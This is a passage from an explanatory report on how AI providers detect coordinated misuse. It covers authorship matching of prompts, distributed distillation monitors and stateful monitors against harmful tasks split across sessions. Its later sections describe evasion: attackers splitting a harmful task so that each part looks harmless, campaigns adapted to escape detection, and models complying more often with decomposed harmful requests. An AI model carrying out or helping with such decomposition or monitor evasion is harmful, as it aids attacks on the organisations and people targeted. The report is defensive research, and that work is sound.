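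Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained such a system on pairs of documents by almost 198,000 authors. They chose the two documents by each author that differed most in subject, so the system could not succeed by matching topics. It learned to give these pairs high scores and documents by different authors low scores, including those on similar subjects. A slower model then read each query text alongside the 100 best candidates and reranked them.

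The researchers tested the system on texts that differed in both topic and genre, such as instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news report about an earthquake. With tens of thousands of candidate authors, the system placed a text by the right author among its first eight suggestions for 48% of queries in one test set and 68% in another. A general-purpose embedding, which mostly captures subject matter, did so for less than 1% in both. This is good evidence that some writing habits persist when the subject changes. However, the typical text had about 580 words in one set and 200 in the other, far more than most prompts, and every query had a correct match among the candidates.

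Shorter texts are much harder to match to an author. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on about 21,000 texts in ten languages, with nearly 22,000 candidate texts to match them against. The systems were not trained further for the task. The best one placed a text by the right author among its first five suggestions 26% of the time. The table gives the best result for each text length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

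| Length of text | Right author in first five suggestions |
|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 18.7% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22.0% |
| 101–500 tokens | 43.9% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54.3% |

Identifying authors by style looks far more accurate when there are few candidates. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a system that was right about 85% of the time when choosing among ten writers of film reviews or blog posts. Another system correctly identified who wrote a piece of computer code about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of programmers. This could matter in hacking cases if the operator wrote the code without AI.

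Specialised knowledge can also reveal who wrote a text. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models correctly named the author of anonymised scientific papers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. A paper contains its author's ideas as well as their style, so this result does not measure writing habits alone.

### Tests on real prompts

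Two studies from 2026 tested authorship analysis directly on prompts. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The median prompt had only 98 characters. After training on most of each user's prompts, the best system identified the right user for 64% of the remaining ones. Every user in the test was also in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the system would handle prompts from unknown users.

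Word choice accounted for most of the result. A system that used only words and two-word phrases reached 63%, while one that used ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached 25%. People's vocabulary changed less from task to task than their style did, perhaps partly because they kept asking about the same things. The researchers also favoured the users with the most prompts and do not mention removing repeated prompts, so template reuse may explain some of the 64%.

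In a harder test, Pham and colleagues examined whether a provider could recognise customers who had switched to an anonymous service, using only their earlier conversations. They removed most repeated prompts and included users the system had never seen. The system recognised 50–75% of about 30 known users of coding agents, but at most about 10% of 500 to 1,500 known WildChat users.

Even these figures are generous, because a user counted as recognised if the system correctly matched just one of their conversations. At the same setting, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of the unknown users to somebody. Results were worse when the earlier conversations were older.

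The coding users were probably easier to recognise because there were fewer of them and programmers return to the same projects. Pham and colleagues had removed file paths and project names, but the subject of the work remained. Rewording experiments also suggest that subject matter was important. Automatic rewording barely reduced recognition in the study by Pham and colleagues, which mainly used embeddings that capture meaning. But it cut accuracy from 64% to 43% in the study by Patel and colleagues, which relied more on exact words.

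Pham and colleagues also grouped conversations without any known users to compare them with. These groupings scored 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while trivial groupings scored 0.1 to 0.3. If precision and recall were both 0.5, about half the conversations in a typical group would belong to other people.

Neither study tested operators who secretly ran several accounts, prompts written by AI agents, or the mixed traffic of a commercial relay. How well authorship analysis works in those cases can only be inferred from its results on ordinary users. It would probably perform worse, because an agent's prompts reflect the agent's style and a relay's account contains many people's writing.

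### Language models that match pseudonymous accounts

A language model can also match accounts by what their owners reveal about themselves. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the personal details in each account's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Embeddings find the accounts with the most similar summaries.
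3. A more capable model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system reports the match only if its confidence is high enough.

In their main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from about 89,000 candidate accounts. They had removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. When the researchers set the threshold so that 99% of reported matches were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

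The people in this test had linked their two profiles publicly, so they may have revealed more than someone trying to hide would. In another test, which matched Reddit users across film forums, the amount of information made a large difference. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

For a model provider, this method should work best on users who share a lot, such as the Chinese and Russian operators who asked ChatGPT to polish their internal reports. An account that only requests short political comments may reveal almost nothing about its owner.

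### From ten candidates to a million accounts

High accuracy among a few candidates does not carry over to a whole platform, because each additional account could produce a false match. When Patel and colleagues increased the number of users from 100 to 1,034, the accuracy of their word-based system fell from 77% to 62%. The system built by Lermen and colleagues scaled better, finding 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision.

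Tests on pairs of texts can be especially misleading. The best system in Huang and colleagues' study had an error rate of 7.6% when deciding whether two texts had the same author. But if a provider used it to compare one seed account with a million unrelated accounts, it would produce about 76,000 false matches.

Many tests also guarantee that there is a match to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when there may be none:

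precision = p × T ÷ (p × T + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of searches that have a correct match. T is how often the system finds that match, and W is how often it names the wrong account instead. F is how often it names an account when no match exists. Suppose T is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%. Precision is then 96% if every search has a match, 33% if one in 100 does, and 0.5% if one in 10,000 does.

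Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system could still find 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 has a correct answer. That estimate deserves little weight because they tested only 5,000 searches without a correct answer. By their own formula, the system could make no more than about one false match per million such searches, and a single false match in 5,000 would be 200 times that rate.

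Pivoting improves the odds because someone whose account a provider has just banned is more likely than an ordinary customer to have another one, and because other evidence can shrink the list of candidates. This matters because a system set to make fewer false matches can also miss more true ones. When Patel and colleagues' word-based system falsely matched 1% of strangers' prompts to one of about 800 known users, it correctly accepted about 17% of known users' prompts. At a stricter setting, with one false match in 10,000, it accepted about 2%.

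Suppose a provider keeps profiles of 800 banned users, 200 of whom have returned under new accounts, and checks one prompt from each account it screens.

| Accounts screened | False-match rate | Returning users flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 33 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 4% |
| 1,000, chosen by payment or network evidence | 1% | 33 | 8 | 81% |

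In this example, writing style is nearly useless for searching the whole platform but quite useful for checking accounts that other evidence has already picked out. Even then, it misses most of the returning users. The 81% figure would be too high if the accounts in the smaller group all used the same program as the banned users.

### Why model outputs are a poor guide to the user

A model writes its answers in its own style, so two strangers who make similar requests get similar text. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a few turns of conversation were enough to identify the model behind a chatbot with 98% accuracy. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models still struggle to imitate everyday authors, so a user who asks a model to copy their own style may not get a close match.

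A chatbot's outputs carry some traces of its developer's fixed instructions. The system in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* compared chatbots whose instructions it had never seen and scored a matching pair above a non-matching one about 77% of the time. This might help a social media company connect two scam chatbots, but a provider that stores prompts can compare the instructions directly.

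Model outputs are much more useful for linking accounts when they match exactly. For example, OpenAI found six tweets from one ChatGPT conversation posted on six X accounts. For authorship analysis, an investigator should compare only what the user typed, not pasted model text, because two users of the same model may otherwise look like one writer.

### Language, working hours and mistakes

Language and working hours can help narrow a list of suspects, but they are weak evidence of a common operator, and they are often correlated. Suppose 2% of a provider's million accounts write in Korean, and 5% of all accounts are active mainly during South Korean office hours. An analyst who treats these traits as independent would expect 1,000 accounts to match on both. But if 80% of the accounts that write in Korean keep those hours, 16,000 match. A shared irregular schedule is better evidence, such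 as two accounts repeatedly stopping and restarting together at odd times.

Recurring mistakes help link accounts to one operator when they are specific to one person or document, such as the same misspelt project name in several accounts. Many other mistakes come from a writer's first language. Russian and Korean have no equivalent of "the", so many of their speakers leave it out in English. A system that treats this as a personal habit could falsely link thousands of strangers, most of them non-native writers.

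People who write in a language that is rare on a platform are also easy to single out. Pham and colleagues excluded non-English conversations from their coding test partly because the language alone would have identified the users. If only three accounts behind a shared address write in Hindi, their language distinguishes them from the others at that address, but it does not show that the three share an operator.

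Accuracy also varies by language. In Huang and colleagues' study, the best system for Chinese placed the right author in its first five suggestions 42.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% for Korean and 19.0% for Russian. Some of the gap may come from differences in the kinds of text collected for each language. Still, a provider can't assume that one threshold will produce the same error rate in every language. The figures are also grouped by the language of the text, so they don't measure how often systems confuse two non-native writers of English.

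A provider could measure that risk before using such a system, as well as checking whether privacy law allows this kind of profiling. It could test the system on pairs of accounts that it knows are unrelated but whose owners share a first language and use the same tools, and count how many pairs the system wrongly links. Testing on random pairs from the whole platform would understate the risk for these users.

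## Can a provider find coordinated accounts from their queries alone?

Comparing prompts and writing style works best when an investigator already has an account to start from, but sometimes a provider has none. A company that spreads illicit distillation over many accounts may leave no shared card or address, and each account may send an ordinary number of requests. The provider must then work out from the requests alone whether some group of customers is behaving in a way that unrelated people would not.

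Khilar, an independent researcher, built a monitor to find coordinated accounts from their queries and tested it on English messages from the WildChat collection. WildChat has no named accounts, so Khilar treated each hashed IP address as an account. The data contain no known distillation campaign, so Khilar added an artificial one to each test week. It had 50 accounts that sent about 1,640 requests in total, or roughly 33 each, which was typical for a user that week. In the main test, the requests were maths problems from MetaMathQA, a public dataset for training models.

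### How the monitor works

Each week the monitor looks for the group of accounts whose requests are most unusual when taken together:

1. Turn each request into an embedding that reflects its meaning.
2. Combine each account's embeddings into a summary of what it asks about.
3. Compare the summary with traffic from the previous four weeks.
4. Find accounts that differ from that traffic in the same way.
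5. Score the group and compare its score with those from past weeks.

For the second step, the monitor calculates several hundred sums for each account. Each has the form:

sum for an account = e^(−iω·x₁) + e^(−iω·x₂) + … , with one term per request

x₁ and x₂ are the embeddings of the account's requests, and ω is a list of random numbers that differs from sum to sum. Each term is like an arrow of length one whose direction depends on the meaning of the request. Arrows for similar requests point the same way and add up, while arrows for unrelated requests mostly cancel. An account with 33 nearly identical requests gets a sum of length close to 33, whereas 33 unrelated requests typically give about √33, or 6.

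Some subjects are always popular, so the third step subtracts what the same number of ordinary requests would have produced:

deviation = (account's sum − number of requests × average per request) ÷ √(number of requests)

The monitor also rescales the result so that common kinds of variation count for less, so an account does not stand out merely for asking about popular subjects.

In the fourth step, the monitor removes the week's average deviation, so that a news event that affects everyone does not link all the accounts. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts, the same measure that Pacheco and colleagues used for shared links on Twitter. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of two accounts' deviations, not their size. In a simpler version of the monitor that also counted size, one person who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the results.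 The monitor then extracts the strongest common pattern (the top eigenvector of the similarity matrix), which gives each account a weight. The smallest set of accounts with half the total weight becomes the candidate group.

The score in the last step is:

score = log(concentration on a broad subject ÷ concentration of near-duplicates)

Both concentrations are 1 for unrelated requests. Suppose two groups each have a broad concentration of 30. If the first group's requests are all worded differently, its near-duplicate concentration might be 2, for a ratio of 15. If members of the second group paste the same text, its near-duplicate concentration might be 20, for a ratio of 1.5. Khilar chose this ratio as the score because innocent groups often share pasted text.

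The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of those from past weeks, which should give false alarms about 1% of the time. Khilar used real weeks for this comparison because shuffling requests between accounts would have erased the innocent coordination that shouldn't trigger an alarm. The provider also has to update the threshold as people's requests change. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

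### The benign-coordination barrier

Some group always has the highest score, even in a week without a campaign. For example, a homework deadline may send hundreds of students to the same problems. The monitor can catch a campaign only if the campaign scores higher than the most distinctive innocent group does in nearly every week. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier and uses three standard statistical results to explain what it means for a provider.

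The first result covers innocent groups that behave exactly like the campaign. If such groups appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of α, then:

chance of catching the campaign ≤ α ÷ π

If false alarms are allowed in at most 1% of weeks (α) and an innocent group appears in 20% of weeks (π), the chance of catching a campaign is at most 5%. This is because a monitor that cannot distinguish the two kinds of group has to flag both equally often. If it caught half of all campaigns, it would also flag the innocent group half the time it appeared, causing false alarms in 10% of weeks. A better algorithm cannot get around this limit, but other evidence, such as payment records, might. The limit requires the two groups' queries to match exactly, which should be rare, although a relay that forwards real people's requests could come close. Khilar did not simulate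 such a relay.

The number of innocent groups also matters. If a week contains ν of them on average, and their scores are independent of each other, the threshold has to satisfy:

share of innocent groups above the threshold ≈ α ÷ ν

With α at 1%, the campaign has to outscore 99% of innocent groups if there is one group a week, and 99.99% if there are 100. Real traffic did not follow this formula closely. The threshold stayed roughly flat as Khilar increased the number of accounts from 250 to 10,000, so the formula is better as a warning than as a way to predict the threshold.

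The third result is more encouraging. If a campaign persists and makes the weekly scores even slightly different from normal, the provider can add up evidence over time:

weeks needed ≈ ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ D

D is the average amount of evidence that one week provides (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between scores with and without the campaign). If α is 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so the provider needs about five weeks if D is 1 and 46 weeks if D is 0.1. By then, a campaign may have collected all the data it wanted.

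Khilar also tested a practical way of adding up evidence, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This method took three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. The simple weekly rule flagged the same campaign in the first week, but it raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of tests without a campaign.

How hard it is to find coordinated accounts from their queries depends on how coordinated the provider's ordinary customers are. Khilar compared the strongest common pattern in real weeks of WildChat data with the strongest in shuffled weeks. A ratio of 1 would mean that users were no more coordinated than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the weeks used to develop the monitor and 2.22 in later weeks. Some of this coordination may come from treating addresses as accounts, since one person may use several addresses. Customers of a model API may well be more coordinated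 than WildChat's users, because companies often run the same script from several accounts.

### A test on 17 later weeks

Khilar chose the design while looking at results from the development weeks, so good results on those weeks could partly reflect tuning. To check, Khilar stopped changing the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table compares the version described above with the plainer one, which also counts the size of deviations, and with a third that scores up to 20 groups a week and keeps the highest score.

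| Result | Plainer version | Direction only | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths campaign caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Innocent benchmark run from ten accounts flagged | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmark run from three accounts flagged | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The monitor therefore worked on weeks that were not used to design it, though it raised false alarms at about twice the intended rate. That rate is less certain than it looks, because Khilar drew many overlapping samples of accounts from each week. All the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

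The last two rows show a serious problem. Khilar simulated customers who divided a maths benchmark, a fixed set of questions for measuring how good a model is at maths, between their accounts. The monitor flagged ten such accounts about as often as it flagged distillation, because it could not detect how anyone planned to use the answers.

Earlier tests had suggested that the monitor detects a shift in subject rather than distillation itself. It caught 94% of campaigns of human-written maths questions and 79% of those with generated ones, although Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated training data. It caught only 62% of campaigns that used a dataset of coding tasks and 1% of those that used Alpaca, which covers many subjects. The maths campaign is therefore close to a best case for the monitor. Campaigns adapted to escape it lowered detection further, in some versions to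 zero.

Khilar did the study alone, but released the code and a log of 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed, so others can check the work.

### Other ways to detect distributed distillation

The closest alternative looks at traffic as a whole. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took batches of 1,500 requests, which could come from any number of accounts, and compared them with batches of normal traffic. Their measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is:

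difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If the two batches cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the three averages are nearly equal and the difference is close to zero. In tests on 14 pairings of attack and normal requests, the detector raised false alarms for 0.3% of normal batches. It caught 59% of batches with 5% attack requests and 93.7% of batches with 10%. An adapted version of CAP, another method from 2026, caught 34.8% of batches with 10% attack requests and had a false-alarm rate of 16.8%.

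Khilar ran the same kind of test on the WildChat development weeks, along with several others:

| Detector | Maths campaign caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's plainer version | 93% | 0.7% |
| Shift in all traffic combined | 71% | 4.1% |
| Method of Liu and colleagues | 60% | 11.6% |
| Fraudar, which looks for dense groups as lockstep detectors do | At most 1% | 2.9% |
| Each account judged separately | At most 1% | 5.3% |

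Liu and colleagues' method had a far higher false-alarm rate in Khilar's test than in their own. This is probably because they took their normal test requests from the same datasets as their reference requests, while Khilar compared each week with earlier ones, when people had been asking about other things. When Khilar set the thresholds so that both methods had exactly 1% false alarms, the simpler monitor still did better, at 80% against 58%. But Khilar chose the conditions and designed one of the methods, so a comparison by someone else would be more convincing.

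Both methods also need a history of normal traffic for reference, and a provider that distillers already target may not have one free of attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, false alarms rose to 62.7% when 5% of the reference requests came from an attack.

Their detector is less useful for pivoting because it flags a batch of traffic without identifying any accounts. Khilar's monitor identifies individual accounts. When the plainer version raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. For a campaign of 50 accounts, that is about 6 to 15, which is a good starting point but not a complete list.

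A provider can also limit what distillers get without linking their accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90–99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) explains that these methods include restricting access to the reasoning a model writes before its answer and blocking requests that try to extract it. The methods can work on each account separately, so they don't depend on solving the problem Khilar studied.

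### When campaign accounts are rare

In each of Khilar's main tests, the 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts. At a provider with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%. Even 24,000 accounts, the total in Anthropic's February accusations, would make up only 2.4% at a provider with a million active accounts.

To test lower shares, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added more innocent accounts from different weeks of the year. The table gives results for the plainer version. The last column shows how often the campaign's 50 accounts would have scored above the threshold if someone had given the monitor a list of them.

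| Accounts in total | Campaign's share | Campaign caught | Correct group above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The campaign remained distinctive enough to detect at every size, but as the number of accounts grew, the monitor increasingly selected the wrong ones. Innocent groups produced stronger common patterns, so the monitor no longer examined the campaign's pattern first. The direction-only version had the same problem, catching every campaign among 1,000 accounts but at most 3% among 2,500 or more.

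The version that scores several groups found 93–100% of campaigns even among 10,000 accounts. However, this result and the table both depend on idealised thresholds, which Khilar set using the same campaign-free data as the test. A provider could not do that in advance. With thresholds a provider could set, the best false-alarm rate in these large populations was 5% rather than 1%. Khilar found no usable detector when campaign accounts were 2.5% or less of the total.

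Mixing accounts from different weeks probably also made the test too easy. Students with the same deadline ask about the same work in the same week, so a real week with 10,000 accounts would contain more of these innocent groups than a mixture of weeks does.

### Expanding from part of a campaign

A seed of known campaign accounts helps with the step that failed because it identifies the group to examine. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. The expanded set contained 96–100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the direction-only version had found almost nothing without a seed.

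This is the study's strongest evidence that pivoting can work on the content of requests. But a provider would not have the idealised thresholds that Khilar again used, and would not know that the campaign had 50 accounts, which is why Khilar added 50.

The second advantage matters a great deal. The seed contained 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts, which left 35 to find. If Khilar added 50 new accounts, at most 35 of them (70%) could have been correct. An investigator who guessed that the campaign had 200 accounts and added that many would have included at least 165 innocent ones. If the campaign had 500 accounts, adding 50 would have missed most of it. The 96–100% figure is the share of the campaign found, and a provider cannot use it to decide when to stop adding accounts.

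The accounts were also unusually easy to connect because all 50 drew on one maths dataset. An operator collecting answers on many subjects might split the subjects between accounts. A seed of maths accounts would then be little help in finding the ones that asked for legal advice or computer code.

The seed could come from a shared payment card or an alarm from the monitor itself, though Khilar's alarms were reliable only when the campaign made up a large share of the accounts. It could also come from a classifier that recognises distillation requests. According to 许, the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

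That rate may apply to requests rather than accounts, so the classifier may be less precise for choosing a seed than it sounds. If each innocent request independently had a 0.1% chance of being blocked, a customer who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One blocked request would therefore be a poor reason to add a busy account to the seed. Repeated blocks would be better evidence, unless they all came from the same harmless script.

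### Adding the timing of requests

A provider that stores requests also knows when each one arrived and when the model finished answering. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether these times alone could expand a seed.

Software that runs a campaign has to choose which account sends each request. Suppose it runs eight processes that share 40 accounts, and each process waits for an answer before sending its next request. No more than eight requests are ever in progress, and when one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. The total therefore stays nearly constant, whereas the total for 40 unrelated people would rise and fall freely. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

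R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each account

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts. If the eight processes are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

To expand a seed, the method ranks every other account by how well its activity fits the seed accounts' activity. An account may tend to be active when the seed accounts are idle, to start just after one of them finishes, or to be active at the same times. The method chooses between these signs by hiding some seed accounts and checking which sign best finds them.

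Khilar tested this by adding simulated campaigns to three separate hours of traffic from Chutes, an AI platform that has published the times of its customers' requests. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method needed 20 minutes of data to rank the rest among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For four common ways of splitting requests between accounts, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen real one 94–100% of the time.

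Even so, the top of the ranking can contain many innocent accounts. With a ranking figure of 95%, an average of 150 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above each campaign account. In an earlier experiment with 703 accounts, the ranking figure was 97% for one type of campaign. But when Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the list as the campaign contained, only 72% belonged to the campaign, and for another type of campaign only 29% did. A seed that was half wrong lowered the ranking figure by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

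Searching without a seed was again much harder. The method failed to find the simulated campaigns in any of the three hours, but it found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour. This range is so narrow that one program was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn. Random assignment would have given the counts a standard deviation of about 14. Khilar could not see who ran the program, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on Chutes.

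A company that spreads its own work over several accounts uses the same kind of software. Khilar included one in the experiments, and the method classified it exactly like a campaign. If a search without a seed (an account already under suspicion) finds every group that shares such software, and there are ten such companies for each campaign, only about 9% of the groups found are campaigns. A reliable seed avoids most of these false alarms because the investigator looks only for accounts connected to it. But timing can show only that accounts share software, so a seed that uses a relay may lead to the relay's other customers.

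### Testing a link by experiment

Besides watching its customers, a provider can change something at random and see which accounts respond. Khilar simulated a provider that slowed down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks over a 12-week period. If other accounts became busier whenever the provider slowed the group, they were probably taking over its work. Ordinary changes in traffic would be unlikely to follow the random schedule, so the test does not need a history of normal weeks.

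The test detected the campaign every time when the suspicious group held about half of the campaign's accounts and the campaign moved its work to the other half. It also flagged an innocent team of 20 accounts in 82–98% of runs, because the team shared a task list and moved tasks to whichever accounts were working. The test takes almost three months and slows the work of any innocent customers in the group.

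Khilar's timing study used a much smaller intervention, in which the provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 0.15 seconds. If a program waits for one of those answers before sending a request from another account, that request also starts late. In live experiments, the delays linked the two halves of several simulated campaigns. The probability that chance alone would produce so strong a result was 0.0005, the lowest value the test could give. The legitimate company's accounts produced the same value.

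## Can monitoring across accounts catch one harmful task split between them?

Khilar's monitors look for accounts that behave alike. They would have trouble catching an operator who gives each account a different part of one harmful task, because the accounts may have little in common and each request may look harmless by itself. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks about batteries, motors and sensors in three separate conversations. Anyone who read only one of those conversations would not know about the robot.

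Separating the parts can also make a model more likely to help. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks. When they asked for everything in one prompt, 18.7% of attempts produced at least half of what the task required. The figure rose to 26% when they spread the request over several messages in one conversation, and to 37.4% when they sent each part in a new conversation. At least two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

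### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the whole attack and combined the results.

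Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At the peak, the group sent several requests a second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, but it does not disclose how many accounts there were or what linked them.

The case is good evidence that harmless-looking tasks can serve a harmful goal, but weaker evidence that operators split tasks between accounts to hide them, because the separate agents may have run under the same few accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic found the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic does not describe that step in its own write-up, though it mentions that it is developing new techniques for investigating "large-scale distributed cyber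 operations".

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. In one espionage operation, run by Chinese speakers against about 50 organisations, a lead agent routinely assigned work to many other agents at once.

### Choosing what to read together

If all the parts appear in one conversation, a monitor can recognise the task fairly easily. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports a 93% success rate for a lightweight monitor that judges each new request together with the earlier ones. However, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that monitors could be very good at recognising a harmful conversation but were poor at identifying when it became harmful.

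When the parts are in different conversations, the provider has to decide which conversations to read together. Reading everything may not work, even if it all fits in a model's context window. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model the complete log of many sessions. Recall fell by about half on attacks that no single session revealed, both for this model and for one that read each session separately. Recall held up when the model read only a ranked selection of up to 50 messages. The test had just 54 scenarios of each kind and used models from one company, but it suggests that selecting the evidence matters more than collecting all of it.

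### How the stateful monitor works

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. Brown and colleagues built one that works across accounts and decides whether to allow each request before the customer gets an answer:

1. A language model reads the new request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor turns the conversation into an embedding that reflects its meaning.
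3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centroid, or average embedding, of each existing group of similar requests and finds the closest group.
4. It adds the request and its score to that group's records, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request or the group looks suspicious enough, a second language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

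The researchers call these groups clusters, but they contain similar requests, not accounts that an investigator has judged to be connected.

The third step follows a simple routing rule:

similarity to a group = request's embedding · group's centroid

if the highest similarity is below a threshold, start a new group; otherwise, join the closest group and update its centroid

The dot stands for the dot product, which is higher when two embeddings are more alike. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and there are three groups. A request with similarities of 0.82, 0.40 and 0.15 to them joins the first group. If its highest similarity were 0.55, it would start a fourth group.

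This rule saves a lot of computing. For a provider with a million earlier requests in 10,000 groups, regrouping everything whenever a request arrives could take around a trillion comparisons, and comparing the new request with every earlier one would take a million. The routing rule needs only 10,000. The saving depends on the threshold, though. If it is too high, almost every request starts its own group, so the computing load rises and evidence never accumulates. A threshold that is too low fills the groups with unrelated requests.

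A group can trigger a review even if none of its requests would do so alone. The monitor adds up the group's highest few scores and triggers a review if the total is above one threshold and each of those scores is above another. Suppose it uses the top three scores, with a minimum of 0.4 each and 1.5 in total. Requests from three accounts with scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 add up to 1.65, so the second model reviews them. A thousand requests scoring 0.1 each would not trigger a review, because the top three add up to only 0.3.

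### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks, in which AI agents worked on parts of a hacking exercise in separate conversations. They mixed the attacks into 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic from coding and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with new samples of that traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests. The ordinary monitor in the table uses the same language model but judges each conversation alone.

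| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary, loose setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful, loose setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

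When both monitors were set to catch 85% of attacks in the larger traffic, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary one. It also detected attacks about 30% earlier. On one measure, the number of harmful steps before detection was 25.4 with the stateful monitor and 37.2 with the ordinary one. This measure counted missed attacks at their full length, so part of the improvement came from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. The stateful monitor added little delay for about 99% of traffic because it seldom called the second model.

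Even the better error rates would be a problem on a real platform, where attacks are much rarer. With 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means 147 wrongful refusals per harmful conversation. That might be acceptable for refusing a single request or choosing cases for an investigator, but not for banning accounts automatically.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two amounts of traffic, but there is good reason to expect it. With more traffic, more requests from unrelated users join each group. Some of these requests look mildly suspicious, and their scores add up just as an attacker's do. To avoid refusing more customers, the provider has to raise the threshold, and it then misses attacks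 that leave only weak evidence. Khilar's benign-coordination barrier is a similar limit. Unrelated users' requests may also take up space in the short list that the second model reads.

The choice of harmless traffic probably made the test easier too. The researchers treated hacking exercises as forbidden in the experiment, though students and security professionals do them legitimately. On a real platform, these people would be the most likely to end up in a group with an attacker, and the results give little indication of how often the monitor would refuse them.

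Brown and colleagues also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack it for two months. Their attempts covered 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Early versions of the monitor sometimes split one attack across neighbouring groups, and they kept ambiguous requests in a group's records for too long, which caused false alarms. The final version therefore considers several nearby groups and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

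The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to get around a model's safeguards, because they reused similar attempts under different user IDs. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. But the testers could work in isolated copies of the monitor, where related requests probably came from the same person more often than they would on a busy platform.

### A topic or an operator?

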